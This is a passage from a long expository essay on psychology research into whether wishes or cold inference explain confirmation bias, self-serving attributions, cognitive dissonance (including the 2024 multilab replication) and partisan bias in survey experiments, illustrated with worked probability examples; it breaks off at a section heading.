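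Wason took his results as evidence that people seek confirmation. Klayman and Ha argued that this confuses testing cases where the hypothesis predicts a "no" with testing the cases most likely to prove it wrong. These are the same cases in Wason's task, but they often differ in other tasks, and a positive test strategy (testing cases where the hypothesis predicts a "yes") can be the better way to find a mistake.

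Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 guests at a conference dinner fall ill. An investigator suspects the oysters, which 50 people ate. The hypothesis is that everyone who ate them fell ill and nobody else did. It is only partly right:

| | Fell ill | Stayed well |
|---|---|---|
| Ate oysters | 30 | 20 |
| Did not eat oysters | 20 | 930 |

An investigator who picks an oyster eater has a 40% chance (20/50) of finding someone who stayed well, which would refute the hypothesis. An investigator who picks someone who did not eat oysters has only about a 2% chance (20/950) of finding someone who fell ill. The positive test is 19 times more likely to reveal the mistake.

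This does not depend on the exact numbers. When a hypothesis picks out about the right number of cases, it produces about as many false positives as false negatives, 20 of each here. But if the condition is rare, the "yes" group is much smaller than the "no" group, so checking someone in it is more likely to reveal a mistake. If a share p of people are ill and the hypothesis picks out the same share, a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely as a negative test to find a mistake. When p is above one half, the negative test is more likely to find one. Klayman and Ha think most hypotheses people test in real life are about fairly rare things, such as which people have a disease or which stars have planets.

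Now suppose that all the shellfish was bad and made 150 people ill, including all 50 who ate the oysters. Every oyster eater the investigator checks is ill, so the oyster hypothesis looks correct. Wason's students were in the same situation, since every set that goes up by two also goes up. The same strategy would have worked if his rule had been narrower than their guesses. If it had been "consecutive even numbers", for example, the student who tried 1 3 5 would have heard "no" and dropped her first rule.

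The investigator could also start from the people who are ill and ask what they ate, and would find that two thirds of them had not eaten oysters. Klayman and Ha count this as positive testing too, because the investigator is examining cases where the illness is known to be present. Wason's students could not do the equivalent, because he gave them one set that fitted the rule and they had to invent the rest.

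Klayman and Ha don't claim that people work all this out. They think that people fall back on positive tests when they have little information about the task or a lot to keep in mind, and can do better in easier conditions. This fits the results of *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), in which undergraduates consistently looked for disconfirming evidence when they only had to assess a hypothesis, but used a different strategy when they also had to come up with hypotheses. So some of what looks like a preference for confirmation may be a useful habit applied where it doesn't suit the task.

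### Interviewing a stranger and stopping early

Mark Snyder and William Swann gave people a hypothesis about a stranger, whereas people in Wason's task came up with their own hypotheses. Some people were asked to find out whether the stranger was an extravert, and others whether the stranger was an introvert. They chose their interview questions from a list. Both groups tended to pick questions suited to someone who already had the trait they were testing for. People testing for extraversion often chose "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?"

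An introvert can answer that question about as well as an extravert can, so the answer has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change the interviewer's mind. Klayman and Ha point out that the mistake is treating an uninformative question as informative, not looking for a "yes". "Are you shy?" is also a positive test, of introversion, and it is informative. Later researchers found that people choose reasonably informative questions when they can, though they still prefer ones where "yes" would support the hypothesis.

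A positive test need not bias a person's conclusion. Someone who asks only questions like "Are you shy?" can still weigh each answer properly. Bias is more likely when a person starts with one hypothesis, looks for support and stops once they have found enough.

Suppose a file on a stranger contains ten true reports, five of friendly acts and five of unfriendly ones. One reader wonders whether the stranger is friendly, looks for friendly acts, and stops after finding three. Another wonders whether the stranger is unfriendly, looks for unfriendly acts, and also stops after finding three. Each reader now has three true reports in favor of the idea they were checking and none against it.

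Someone who looks for friendly acts in this file is certain to find three. Finding them shows only that the file contains at least three, which would also be true of many files on unfriendly people. If the first reader had picked reports at random, the chance of getting three friendly ones in a row would have been 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8, or one in twelve, and that result would have been decent evidence that the file was mostly favourable. Each reader goes wrong by forgetting how they searched and treating the result as a fair sample, which they can do without caring what the stranger is like.

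The student in the exam example also stopped looking after finding enough to blame. In the hot explanation, the student stopped because the conclusion was welcome. But the readers of the file stop at the same point only because their question seems answered. Stopping early isn't always a mistake, since searching takes time.

Wason's results are consistent with this. Students who first announced a wrong rule had tried 3.7 sets on average, compared with eight for those who were right first time. But stopping early may not have caused the mistakes, because a student who hears "no", or whose favourite idea fails, has a reason to carry on that other students don't have.

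*How context influences the processing of relevant information and judgment accuracy*, a more recent study of how people diagnose misconceptions, has the same limitation. People used 2.8 pieces of information per case in the 190 judgments where they began with a single hypothesis and kept it, and 3.7 in the 215 where they began with several or changed their minds. That difference is small given how much individual cases varied. Easy cases may have needed less information and suggested only one hypothesis. The comparison also treats the judgments as independent, although each participant made five.

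### Can a few beliefs explain many biases?

If people favour whatever hypothesis they start with, it matters which one that is. In *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, Oeberst and Imhoff (2023) propose that 17 biases, which psychologists have mostly studied separately, arise because people search for, interpret and remember information in ways that fit six basic beliefs. They call this belief-consistent information processing.

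| Basic belief | One of the biases it might explain |
|---|---|
| My experience is a reasonable reference | Overestimating how many people share one's opinions |
| I make correct assessments of the world | Thinking that other people are more biased than oneself |
| I am good | Crediting oneself for success and blaming circumstances for failure |
| My group is a reasonable reference | Treating one's own group as typical of a larger one |
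| My group is good | Judging the same act more kindly when a group member does it |
| People's attributes, not their context, shape outcomes | Explaining what others do by their character |

Supporters of opposite sides in a conflict often watch the same news report and each think it is biased against their side. A hot explanation would be that they want their side to look good. Oeberst and Imhoff think the viewers' trust in their own judgment is enough to explain it. Someone who thinks they see the conflict accurately, and notices that the report describes it differently, will conclude that the report is slanted.

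They also explain how this trust could arise without a wish. People's everyday expectations, such as that night will follow day or that their keys are where they left them, are nearly always right. They don't notice many of their mistakes, because they rarely find out what other people were thinking or what would have happened otherwise. From this they naturally generalise to "I make correct assessments". They don't give others the same credit because they don't have the same access to others' experience.

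Oeberst and Imhoff accept that a wish may strengthen any of these biases, but they deny that a wish is needed. Much of their evidence comes from studies like Wason's and Snyder and Swann's. They add that people remain biased even when they are trying not to be. Asking people to look for arguments against their current view does help. If one process produces all 17 biases, this instruction should reduce every one of them.

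Their argument is weakest for the belief "I am good", which matters most to the dispute between hot and cold explanations. They work through only the first two beliefs in detail. Finding one's keys is a reason to trust one's judgment, but not obviously a reason to think one is good. People might believe "I am good" because they want to, and then the process would still start with a wish, even if everything after it were cold.

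Another objection is that belief-consistent processing may not be one process. Teovanović and Berthet (2024), in *On a generality of confirmation bias*, measured bias in how people search for information, weigh it and recall it. The three biases were only modestly related, too weakly to indicate a reliable general factor. Berthet, Teovanović and de Gardelle (2024), in *A common factor underlying individual differences in confirmation bias*, did find a common factor, "at least to some extent". In that study, 200 people did nine tasks based on the 2-4-6 task, the interview task and another classic test of hypothesis testing, according to an earlier version entitled *A common factor underlying confirmation bias in hypothesis testing tasks*. The two findings are compatible because these tasks have more in common with one another than searching for evidence has with recalling it.

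Oeberst and Imhoff also overstate the contrast with Bayesian updating. They say that a piece of information means the same to every Bayesian, so Bayesians could not rate the same study differently because of their prior beliefs. But in the earlier example of a source that may be unreliable, the believer and the disbeliever both followed Bayes' rule and ended up with very different opinions of the source. Some of what Oeberst and Imhoff call biased processing may be correct inference from different beliefs.

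*Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (Simon and Read, 2023) offers another simple account. It explains many biases with one principle, that people adjust their beliefs, goals and interpretations until they fit together. On this account, a strong wish can make the rest fit it, just as a strong belief can. Oeberst, Mischkowski and Imhoff (2025), in *Belief-Consistent Information Processing or Coherence-Based Reasoning*, consider this account compatible with their own, which they treat as largely a special case of it in which the starting belief stays fixed and everything else adjusts. If they are right, simplicity is not a good reason to leave wishes out of the explanation.

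Oeberst and colleagues also predict that a belief an experimenter has just suggested will bias people only if it doesn't conflict with something they already believe and they don't face clear evidence against it. The researchers know of no direct test, but they mention a result that seems to conflict with the prediction. In 2012, Lars Hall and colleagues secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, and the people went on to explain and justify opinions they had not expressed. They may have done so only to avoid looking careless, in which case they had a stake in the answer.

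### When one mistake is worse than another

Most people who test a hypothesis care about the consequences of getting it wrong, even if they don't care which answer is right. Klayman and Ha give the example of a personnel director who would much rather turn away a good applicant than hire an incompetent one, and so should check up on the applicants who seemed competent. With a serious contagious disease, missing a case is worse than treating someone by mistake, so doctors should recheck the people who tested negative.

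In 1993, the psychologist James Friedrich reinterpreted confirmation bias by arguing that people test hypotheses mainly to avoid serious mistakes, and that finding the truth is often secondary. Yaacov Trope and Akiva Liberman described the process in terms of thresholds, meaning how confident a person has to be before accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. People require more confidence to accept a hypothesis when wrongly accepting it would have worse consequences.

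If only mistakes have a cost, Rigoli's threshold becomes simple. A person should accept the hypothesis when the odds in its favour are above:

cost of wrongly accepting / cost of wrongly rejecting

Suppose a walker finds a mushroom and wonders whether it is edible. The walker would lose 99 units by eating a poisonous one and 1 unit by throwing away an edible one, and so needs to be more than 99% sure the mushroom is edible before eating it. Someone sorting photographs of mushrooms loses 1 unit for either mistake, and so needs to be only more than 50% sure before labeling one edible.

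The sorter and the walker both start with even odds that a mushroom is edible. Each good sign, such as the right colour of gills, is three times as likely in an edible mushroom as in a poisonous one. One good sign takes the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%, and the sorter can stop and label the mushroom edible. The walker needs odds above 99 to 1, which takes five good signs, because four give only 81 to 1. If the first sign is bad and equally strong, the walker then needs six good ones and may well give up.

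The walker concludes that the mushroom is poisonous after one sign, but that it is edible only after five, which looks like a bias toward "poisonous". A simple hot explanation, in which people believe what they would like to be true, predicts the opposite, because the walker would much prefer the mushroom to be edible. The error-cost account falls between hot and cold. What people want affects how they reason, but they are not aiming at a particular conclusion. The walker's desire to stay alive, for example, determines how long the search goes on.

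Whether a case stays in the middle depends on what the person stands to gain or lose. The walker loses 99 units only if the belief is wrong. James, in Rigoli's model, gets his bonus whether or not he is right, so he has a directional goal. A mother whose son is accused of theft may have reasons of both kinds. If she wrongly thinks him guilty, she may lose him, and that loss would result from her error. But believing him guilty would be painful even if he were guilty, and if that pain makes her demand more evidence, the explanation is hot.

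The philosopher Alfred Mele used the error-cost account to argue that people can deceive themselves without knowing the truth and planning to hide it. A desire makes one mistake seem worse than the other, which affects what evidence a person looks for and when they stop looking, and they end up with a belief that the evidence doesn't support. Mele also used the account to explain why people sometimes believe things they wish were false. A jealous husband may decide on flimsy evidence that his wife is unfaithful because wrongly trusting her seems worse to him than wrongly suspecting her. This explanation still relies on desire, since the husband would not fear that mistake so much if he didn't care about his wife.

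The general idea has some experimental support. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, how students tested hypotheses seemed to depend on how desirable the possible outcomes were, as well as on the logic of the problem. Klayman and Ha cite other experiments in which people tried to repeat good results when the tests themselves brought rewards. They compare this to a university that admits only the applicants it expects to do well. The university never learns how the others would have done, because finding out would mean admitting students it expects to fail. Its evidence about its admissions criteria is therefore one-sided, even if nobody there cares whether the criteria are right.

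However, these findings are mostly about what people do, and people may need different amounts of evidence to act and to believe. The walker can throw the mushroom away while thinking that it is probably edible. The orchard experiment had a similar problem. To explain a biased belief, the account has to add that people also stop doubting once they have decided what to do. Researchers also need to measure separately how bad each mistake seems to people. Otherwise they can explain any stopping point by supposing that one mistake seemed worse.

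### Unnecessary is not the same as absent

Wason's experiment shows that people can settle on a wrong answer without wanting it to be true. It doesn't rule out that wishes affect the reasoning of people who do have a stake, and Oeberst and Imhoff themselves expect wishes to make biases stronger.

A desire could affect beliefs through the same habits that these experiments revealed. *Hedonism as a motive for information search* reports that people chose information partly because it was pleasant. The information was positively biased, and those who sought it ended up with more positive beliefs, which they held more confidently than people who had seen more accurate information. They may have wanted only to feel good while reading, not to reach a particular belief, but that desire still affected their beliefs.

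Nobody in Wason's experiment had a favourite rule, so he could not find out whether people stop testing sooner when they like the answer. To test this, an experimenter has to randomly assign which answer each person wants, as Kunda suggested.

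## Laboratory experiments that vary what people want to be true

Psychologists first looked for the effect of wishes in how people explain their own successes and failures. In a typical experiment, people did a task, heard that they had done well or badly, and said how much the result owed to their own ability and effort and how much to luck or the difficulty of the task. Experimenters often made up the feedback so that they could assign success and failure at random. People tended to take credit for success and to blame something else for failure. Psychologists call explanations of why something happened "attributions", and they call this pattern self-serving attribution.

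Most people, like the student in the exam example, both hope and expect to do well, so random feedback alone cannot separate the effect of the hope from that of the expectation.

### Credit for success and excuses for failure

In 1975, Dale Miller and Michael Ross reviewed these experiments and found little support for the general claim that people make self-serving attributions. They found some evidence that people take too much credit for success, but only minimal evidence that they protect themselves after failure. This is a problem for a hot explanation, since failure is when people most need an excuse.

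Miller and Ross argued that even the credit-taking might not involve a wish, because people expect their actions to succeed and see a success as something they brought about. People may also notice a closer connection between what they do and what happens when things are improving. Suppose a teacher gives a pupil one, then two, then three hours of help a week, and the pupil's marks rise from 40 to 55 to 70. A second pupil gets the same hours and scores 40 every time. The teacher has good reason to think that the extra hours helped the first pupil and did nothing for the second. (A stricter teacher might wonder whether the lessons were any good.)

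They also suggested that people misjudge how much an outcome depends on what they do. Suppose a light comes on 80% of the time, whether or not anyone presses a button. Someone who presses the button 50 times sees the light about 40 times, and may feel in control if they never check what happens without pressing. If the light came on only 20% of the time, they would see it about ten times and feel that the button hardly worked. The button does nothing in either case, so they are wrong to take credit when the light comes on often, but they can make that mistake without wanting the credit.

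Researchers tried to show that wishes affect reasoning by making the task matter more, for example by telling some people that it measured intelligence. In 1982, Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi argued that such experiments could not settle the dispute, because either side could explain any result. If people who fail an "intelligence test" make more excuses than people who fail a "game", a hot theorist will say that they had more to lose, while a cold theorist will say that the low score surprised them more, because university students have good evidence that they are intelligent but no idea how good they are at an unfamiliar game.

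If the people who failed the "intelligence test" made fewer excuses instead, the cold theorist could say that they treated a serious test as stronger evidence. The hot theorist could say that they wanted to be admired and knew that excuses look bad, and there is some support for this. According to *Attributing the causes of group performance*, people explain events in ways less favourable to themselves when observers know their history and could contradict them, or when later events could prove them wrong. This suggests a motive, but the motive may be to avoid being caught out, which affects what people say more than what they believe.

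Little's later proof concerns two precise models that make the same predictions, whereas Tetlock and Levi's problem was that neither side had a precise model. Tetlock and Levi recommended building one, and Anderson and Slusher (1986) built one with two stages. What people want affects which background knowledge they draw on, and they then use that knowledge to choose an explanation. For example, a student who hears that a puzzle measures intelligence might think of exams and explain the score by ability or revision, while a student who hears that it is a game might think of luck. In this model, a wish affects what comes to mind, but people can then choose an explanation by ordinary inference from it.

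### Evidence that threatens only some readers

Another approach is to give everyone the same evidence and vary who has something to lose if it is true. In Kunda's 1987 study, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a serious disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced by the article than women who consumed little, but consumption made no such difference among men.

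The men's responses count against an explanation that involves no wish. People who consume a lot of caffeine may doubt the article because they know more about caffeine or have read reassuring things about it, but in that case the men who consumed a lot should have doubted it too. Kunda also included a control in which the health threat was mild, and there the women who consumed a lot were no more doubtful than the others. This is hard to explain by a general belief that caffeine is harmless to women, which should have made them doubt the mild threat as well.

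However, a cold explanation is still possible. A woman who has drunk a lot of coffee for years and feels well has some evidence about what coffee does to women. Suppose she would have had a 30% chance of noticing symptoms by now if caffeine caused a serious disease, and a 2% chance if it caused only a mild condition, and that nobody gets either without caffeine. Her good health has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 for the claim that caffeine causes the serious disease, and 0.98 for the claim that it causes the mild one. If she started at even odds on each claim, she should now be 41% confident of the first and 49% confident of the second. A woman who hardly drinks coffee learns almost nothing from her own health, and a man learns nothing from his about a disease that only women get.

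These invented numbers reproduce the whole pattern, but they depend on the disease showing itself quickly. If it takes decades to develop, the cold reading is much weaker. Another difficulty is that the women chose their own coffee habits. Women who heed serious health warnings may already have given up coffee, and the warning would then convince the abstainers more for reasons unrelated to what the coffee drinkers want.

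The threatened women, who drank a lot of coffee, may also have just read the article more carefully. If they did, and it had real weaknesses, their doubt could have come from an accuracy goal. Kunda describes an experiment in which women tried to work out what influenced a man's decisions about whom to date. Those who expected to go on a date with him used more accurate and complex methods than the others. An experimenter could test this explanation of the coffee drinkers' doubt by using two articles, one sound and one flawed. Careful readers should be more convinced than others by the sound article, whereas women who want to reject the conclusion should resist both. The motives are hard to separate even in the dating experiment because, as Kunda points out, the women may have hoped to find that the man preferred women like themselves.

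### The same test result as good or bad news

Peter Ditto and David Lopez came closer to randomly assigning what people wanted to be true. In studies they published in 1992, people put their saliva on a strip of paper to test for an enzyme condition that the researchers had invented, and watched for the strip to change colour. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed. Some people had been told that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had a deficiency that could lead to illness.

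So everyone saw the same thing, and random assignment determined whether it was good or bad news. People getting bad news took longer to decide the test was finished and were more likely to test themselves again. They also rated the test as less accurate and listed more irregularities in their recent lives, such as poor sleep, that might have affected the result.

Disliking the answer could explain why they checked harder, but so could expecting to be healthy, as most people do. Suppose someone is 95% sure they don't have the deficiency, and a strip that is going to change has a 20% chance of not having done so after half a minute. After half a minute, the person sees that their strip hasn't changed.

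If an unchanged strip means illness, a person who sees one this early could be ill (0.05) or healthy with a slow strip (0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19). The probability that they are healthy is still 0.19/0.24, or 79%, so it makes sense to keep waiting. If an unchanged strip means health, the person could be healthy (0.95) or ill with a slow strip (0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01). The probability that they are healthy is then 99%, and they can stop. Both people have followed Bayes' rule, and the one with bad news waits longer, retests, and suspects the strip.

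The difference disappears if people start out thinking illness and health are equally likely. A strip that is still unchanged after half a minute then leaves each person 83% sure of the result it indicates, whether that is illness or health. If people with bad news still waited longer, their expectations could not explain why.

Ditto and Lopez tried to rule out expectation as the cause of their results, but this is hard to do completely. An experimenter can control what people hear about how common a condition is, but people who feel well may reasonably think they are less likely than average to have it. To deal with this, the experimenter can ask people before the test how likely they think the bad result is, then compare those who gave the same estimate. But what people want to be true may already have influenced their estimates.

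The error-cost account, in which people demand more evidence before risking the worse mistake, explains this behavior less well than one might expect. Missing a real illness is usually worse than worrying about an imaginary one, so people who want to avoid the worse mistake should recheck the good result, but participants rechecked the bad one.

Of the experiments so far, this one gives the strongest evidence that a wish biases reasoning. Participants all saw the same thing and were randomly assigned to conditions, which avoids the problem of coffee drinkers differing from other women. A cold explanation needs only the fact that people expect to be well. It can be tested by giving a clean result to people who expect to be ill, because they should then be the ones who wait, retest and blame the strip.

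### Arguing against one's own view

In the experiments above, people already wanted to be clever or healthy. In research on cognitive dissonance, the experimenter tries to create a new wish by getting people to do something that conflicts with what they think.

The theory comes from the psychologist Leon Festinger, who proposed in 1957 that holding two inconsistent thoughts is uncomfortable and that people try to get rid of the discomfort. Someone who opposes higher tuition fees and has just written an essay in favour of them has two such thoughts. They can't undo the essay, but they can decide that higher fees are not so bad. This is a hot explanation because the person now wants to hold that opinion for the relief it brings, whether or not they would like it to be true.

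Festinger and James Carlsmith tested the theory by having people do dull tasks and then, for either a small or a large payment, tell someone else that the tasks were enjoyable. Those who got the small payment later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who got the large one. In Festinger's account, a large payment is a good enough reason for saying something untrue and a small one isn't, so people who got the large payment had little discomfort to get rid of.

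In 1967, Bem offered a cold explanation of the same results. He argued that people often have no clear inner record of what they think, so they work it out from what they do, much as an onlooker would. Someone who praises a task for a lot of money would probably have said the same thing whether or not they liked it, so their praise is weak evidence that they did (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Someone who praises it for almost nothing is more likely to have enjoyed it. In Bem's account, which he called self-perception, people apply this reasoning to themselves, and neither discomfort nor a wish plays any part. To support it, he described such experiments to outsiders, who had no discomfort to relieve, and asked them to guess what the participants thought. Their guesses followed the same pattern as the participants' own answers.

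An obvious objection to Bem's account is that participants, unlike an onlooker, know what they thought before the experiment. But when Bem and Keith McConnell asked people in 1970 to recall their earlier opinions, those who had changed their minds tended to remember their new opinion as their old one. If people have lost track of their old opinion, it makes sense for them to infer what they think from their behaviour. A follower of Festinger could reply that forgetting is one way people get rid of the discomfort. Bem's account has the advantage that it could apply to a reasoner with no feelings, which is one reason it is relevant to the dissonance experiments that researchers have since run on the language model GPT-4o.

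### Blaming the feeling on a pill

Because Festinger's account and Bem's predicted the same opinions, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper looked for a way to change the discomfort without changing the behaviour. In 1974, they gave students a pill with no active ingredient. They told some that it would make them tense, some that it would relax them, and some that it would have no side effects. The students then wrote in favour of a policy they opposed. The experimenters told some that they were free to refuse, and instructed the others to write.

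Among the students who were free to refuse, those who expected no side effects from the pill shifted toward what they had written, as in earlier studies. Those who thought it would make them tense did not, and those who thought it would relax them shifted even more than the group expecting no side effects.

Festinger's account explains this well. Writing the essay makes people tense. If they can blame a pill, they learn nothing about their opinions from the tension, and they have no reason to change their minds to get rid of it. If they still feel tense just after taking something that is supposed to relax them, the conflict must seem worse.

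Bem's account has trouble explaining the result because it depends on what people wrote and why they wrote it, and those were the same whatever the pill was supposed to do. In each case, an onlooker would see a student freely writing in favour of a policy, and should draw the same conclusion about what the student thinks. The study suggests that a feeling was necessary for the change, which favours a hot account.

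A cold theorist can still explain this result by treating tension as evidence. A student who feels uneasy while writing might conclude that the issue is less clear-cut than they thought, and give more weight to the arguments on the page. The unease is no longer a sign of doubt if the student can attribute it to a pill, and it is a stronger sign if they feel it despite taking a relaxing pill. People would then be using their feelings to work out what they think, rather than changing their minds to feel better. This could also explain the tranquilliser result that Kunda relied on, since a calmer person would have less unease to interpret. But the explanation needs an extra assumption that Bem did not make, and an uneasy student could just as well conclude that they disagree with what they are writing.

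Other dissonance experiments supported the same conclusion. Researchers reported that people changed their opinions less if they had first affirmed something they valued, even though the affirmation doesn't change what anyone could infer from the essay. They also reported that people felt less discomfort after changing their opinions.

In 1977, Russell Fazio, Zanna and Cooper proposed that Bem's account and dissonance theory are each right about different cases. When people argue for a position that is stronger than their own but still acceptable to them, they feel no discomfort and may infer from what they wrote that they hold the stronger view. When they argue for a position they reject, discomfort drives the change in their attitude. In the experiment, giving people something else to blame for their feelings stopped the change only when they had argued for a position they rejected.

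### The 2024 replication

All this evidence came from small studies. Their central finding was that people change their minds more when they feel free to refuse the task. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this finding with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Reviewers approved the design and the main analyses before anyone collected data.

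The study was based on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, in which 30 students wrote about a ban on alcohol on campus. That experiment had an effect size of 2.40 standard deviations, enough to put the average person in one group above about 99% of people in the other. It is hard to believe that writing a short essay had such a large effect.

At most laboratories, students gave their opinion on a rise in tuition fees in a survey at least a week before the experiment. They then came in for what looked like a set of unrelated studies. They read that a university committee was considering a large increase in fees, already had enough arguments against it, and wanted arguments in favour. They had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs, which would supposedly go to the committee.

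The experimenter told one group that taking part was "completely up to you", asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form. The experimenter simply told a second group to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, served as a comparison and wrote about other policies that future committees might look into, so they did not argue against their own views. Students then rated the fee increase and their own freedom to decline from 1 to 9, and their feelings while writing from 1 to 5.

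| | Free to refuse, wrote for the increase | Told to write for the increase | Free to refuse, wrote on other policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| How free they felt to decline | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the increase afterwards | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

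The students who could refuse felt much freer than those who could not, but ended up with almost the same opinion of the fee increase. The effect size was −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04, so any effect in the predicted direction is probably tiny. The result didn't vary significantly between laboratories, some of which had previously found the classic effect.

Students who argued for the increase in their essays became less opposed to it than students who wrote about something else (effect size 0.26), though they still disliked it. Nearly half of the change since the earlier survey also occurred in the third group, who had not argued for the increase. Some of this may be noise, because the average student started at about 1.6 on a scale that begins at 1, and students at the bottom could only move up.

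Vaidis and colleagues also avoided a problem in the older studies, where researchers traditionally dropped participants who refused to write the essay or argued for the wrong side, sometimes around a fifth of a group. People with the strongest opinions are the most likely to do this and the least likely to change their minds, so dropping them makes the group look more persuaded than it was. In the replication, this practice would have removed 11% of the students who were free to refuse and 6% of those who were told to write. When Vaidis and colleagues repeated their analysis without these students, choice still made no difference.

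Many of Festinger's successors considered free choice essential, and the result counts against that view. It also counts against Bem's explanation. If people infer their opinions from their behaviour, they should infer more from an essay they chose to write than from one they wrote on instruction. Vaidis and colleagues instead reject Bem's explanation because the students who argued for the increase felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the rest. This objection is weaker, because Bem said that discomfort is not needed to explain the change, and people can feel uncomfortable without the discomfort causing them to change their minds.

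Students who felt more uncomfortable or conflicted ended up less favourable to the fee increase. When the researchers controlled for these feelings, the effect of writing the essay got slightly larger, whereas it should have shrunk if the feelings were producing it. This doesn't refute Festinger, because students with the strongest objections to higher fees may have felt worst and changed least. Vaidis and colleagues are also cautious about the result, since they did not design the study to test the role of feelings. Still, the largest experiment on dissonance provides no good evidence that discomfort changed anyone's mind.

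A simpler cold explanation is that the students persuaded themselves. Someone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees, and none thinking of reasons against, will have more reasons in favour in mind when asked their opinion. The effect should be the same whether or not they could have refused, which is what the replication found. The search for reasons is one-sided, as in the example of the file on a stranger, except that here the experimenter chose the side. Vaidis and colleagues accept that they can't rule out this explanation.

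Their objection is that self-persuasion doesn't explain why the writers felt conflicted. But a cold theorist can accept that people feel conflicted when they argue against themselves and deny only that the feeling changes their opinion. A hot theorist can also accept self-persuasion as part of the explanation. Kunda complained that dissonance researchers had studied what causes the discomfort and neglected how people get rid of it. One obvious way to get rid of it is to look for good reasons to support what one has done.

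### Whether the students felt free enough

Defenders of dissonance theory objected that the replication had not really removed choice. Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that students in the low-choice group rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, higher than in most earlier studies. These students may have felt responsible for their essays and experienced as much dissonance as the high-choice group. The table fits this, since both groups of essay writers reported the same discomfort. In another commentary, Pauer and colleagues suggested that modern consent forms make everyone feel free. They reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued for the increase, those who felt freer changed their opinions more.

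Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*. They found nine earlier studies whose authors had interpreted the results as support for the theory, although the low-choice group had felt even freer. They also argued that strong opinions may explain the correlation in the reanalysis, because students who hold them may both feel less free to write against them and be less willing to change them. They conceded that the level of perceived choice is a reason for some scepticism about their result.

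The critics may be right that the replication varied choice without varying dissonance. If so, its result isn't evidence against the theory, but it isn't evidence for it either, and the earlier evidence is weak. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 earlier studies that used the essay task and varied choice. The median study had 13.5 people per condition, and the largest had 70. A study needs 86 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43, which is typical for social psychology. A study of median size would detect such an effect only about one time in five. Getting so many successes from such small studies suggests that researchers left a good number of failures unpublished.

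The pill study had 70 people in seven conditions, the tranquilliser experiment had 60 in six, and one of the experiments on affirming values had six people per condition. These studies seemed to show that a feeling is necessary, but they are about as small as the studies behind the choice effect that the replication failed to find. Zanna and Cooper's pill result also depends on that effect. If students who are free to refuse don't change their minds any more than students who aren't, it is unclear what the pill was supposed to have removed.

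One response is to study stronger conflicts than an essay can create. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, draws on studies of military conscription, fraternity hazing and groups whose prophecies failed. The people in these studies have far more at stake than students who spend five minutes writing an essay. But they also differ from their comparison groups in many more ways, which makes cold explanations harder to rule out.

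A large version of the pill study would better test the two accounts. It could compare essay writers who think their pill makes people tense with essay writers who think it does nothing, without varying choice. If blaming the pill removes the small shift that comes from writing the essay, discomfort probably contributes to that shift. If the shift is the same in both groups, self-persuasion is the better explanation.

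## Political survey experiments

Dissonance researchers had to create a wish in students by asking them to write an essay. Researchers who study politics don't need to, because committed party supporters already want certain things to be true, such as that crime fell under their president. But these supporters usually also believed those things before taking part in any experiment.

### The two standard designs

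In an outcome-switching experiment, such as the death-penalty study, everyone reads about a study with the same methods, but some people read that it found one result and others that it found the opposite. *Bayesian or biased?* describes a 2013 example by the legal scholar Dan Kahan, who had Americans take the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short measure of how analytically people think. He told them it measured open-minded and reflective thinking. Some then read that people who accept climate change score higher on the test, and others read that people who doubt climate change do. People on the left judged the test more valid if they had read that those who accept climate change score higher, and people on the right judged it more valid if they had read that doubters do.

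In a party-cue experiment, researchers vary which party is said to endorse a policy while keeping the policy the same. In 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed Democrats and Republicans a welfare policy and told them either that most Democrats in Congress strongly supported it or that most Republicans did. Both groups liked the policy better when told their own party supported it.

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) pooled 51 experiments of these kinds, with 18,815 American participants. People rated material more favourably when it suited their politics, with an average correlation of 0.245 (95% confidence interval 0.208 to 0.280). With two groups of equal size, this is a gap of about half a standard deviation. The average person who saw the version that suited their politics would rate it more highly than about 69% of those who saw the version that didn't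 suit theirs.

| Experiments or participants | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| All 51 experiments | 0.245 |
| Experiments that switched the content | 0.236 |
| Experiments that switched the source | 0.251 |
| Liberals | 0.235 |
| Conservatives | 0.255 |
| Published experiments (42) | 0.266 |
| Unpublished experiments (9) | 0.139 |

Ditto and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies widely around the average, from almost nothing in some experiments to about 0.49 in others. Two of the best-known experiments, the death-penalty study and Cohen's welfare study, found the largest effects of the 51 (0.64 and 0.70, respectively), with only 48 and 79 people. The unpublished experiments found about half as much bias as the published ones, although a separate check gave no sign that researchers had withheld experiments that failed to find bias.

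The pattern is real, though smaller than the famous examples suggest. Ditto and colleagues call it a bias on the principle that an irrelevant change in how information is presented should not change anyone's judgment of it. They left out experiments that measured only people's opinion of a policy after reading about it, because two people who start far apart and update equally will still disagree at the end. They wanted ratings of the material itself, because the quality of a study doesn't depend on what its reader thinks of the death penalty.

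### What else the treatment changes

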